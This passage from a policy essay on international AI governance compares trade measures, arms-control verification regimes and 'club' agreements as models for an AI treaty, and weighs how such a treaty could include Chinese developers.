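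Export controls on chips are a poor model for such measures. A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions by joining, but a Chinese company can't escape American chip controls by adopting better safeguards. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), to which several Chinese technology companies contributed, says such controls make countries less willing to cooperate.

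Even well-designed trade measures need enough members at the outset. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) find that linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game, in which a country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. The threat of exclusion is stronger when more large markets take part.

Funding would do less to change the behaviour of leading AI developers, which are already rich. It could matter more to countries without such companies, which might join in return for access to models, computing power or technical help.

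### Could inspectors verify an AI treaty?

Arms control replaces trust with inspection. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, examine several agreements, four of which appear below.

| Agreement | Who checks | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reports violations to the UN Security Council | An opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002 |
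| US–Russian START treaties | Each country inspects the other and watches by satellite | Russia suspended its participation in the latest treaty in 2023 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | An international body that can send inspectors to any member | Syria used chemical weapons and obstructed inspections |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nobody, since states report on themselves | Defectors exposed a secret Soviet programme |

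Existing AI pledges are closest to the last row. The United States rejected one proposal for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because it might reveal companies' proprietary information, and AI companies now give the same reason for withholding evidence. In two of the four cases, people other than inspectors exposed the violation, so protecting whistleblowers would be valuable even under a treaty with strong inspections.

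Inspectors could count some of the things AI depends on, such as chips and large data centres. They would find it much harder to tell what a data centre was training, and a finished model, unlike a warhead, is easy to copy. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) reject proposals for an AI version of the IAEA because AI and nuclear technology are so different.

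*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper, is even more pessimistic. It compares AI with successful arms control on eight dimensions and finds AI harder to control on all of them. It argues, among other things, that verification is impossible and barriers to entry are low. Both claims seem too strong for the most advanced models, because a developer that needs an enormous data centre faces a high barrier to entry and can't easily hide the building. The claims fit smaller or copied models better.

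A treaty also needs consequences for violations. Finke assumes that the signatories couldn't physically stop one another's AI development and concludes that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. On that assumption, even a binding treaty would rely on much the same reputational pressure as a pledge, though inspectors would make a violation easier to prove.

### Small clubs

In 1994 Barrett predicted that environmental agreements would be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow, and VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* argues that climate talks have regularly proved him right. The economist William Nordhaus has suggested that a narrow agreement could grow if it were set up as a "climate club". *Earth stewardship* explains that members would give each other trade benefits that outsiders couldn't get, and that outsiders could join by adopting similar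 climate policies.

A club suits AI better than it suits climate, because a narrow agreement could still cover most of the leading AI developers. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a U.S.-led coalition to set AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Such a club could offer members early access to new models or shared warnings about attacks, and it could reduce accidents at their own laboratories from the day it began.

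An AI agreement would do much less about misuse if capable Chinese developers stayed outside it. Palacio argues that an agreement can't be legitimate if it looks like an alliance against China. More than 20 leaders called in September 2026 for mandatory testing and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Chatham House, a British think tank, warns that the UN's need for consensus could reduce any AI deal to what the least willing countries would accept.

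A club could start small and still stay open to China if it published one set of conditions for all developers and admitted any that met them. The United States would then have to accept a Chinese company that passed the audits, and China would have to let outsiders audit its companies, but neither government has agreed to this.
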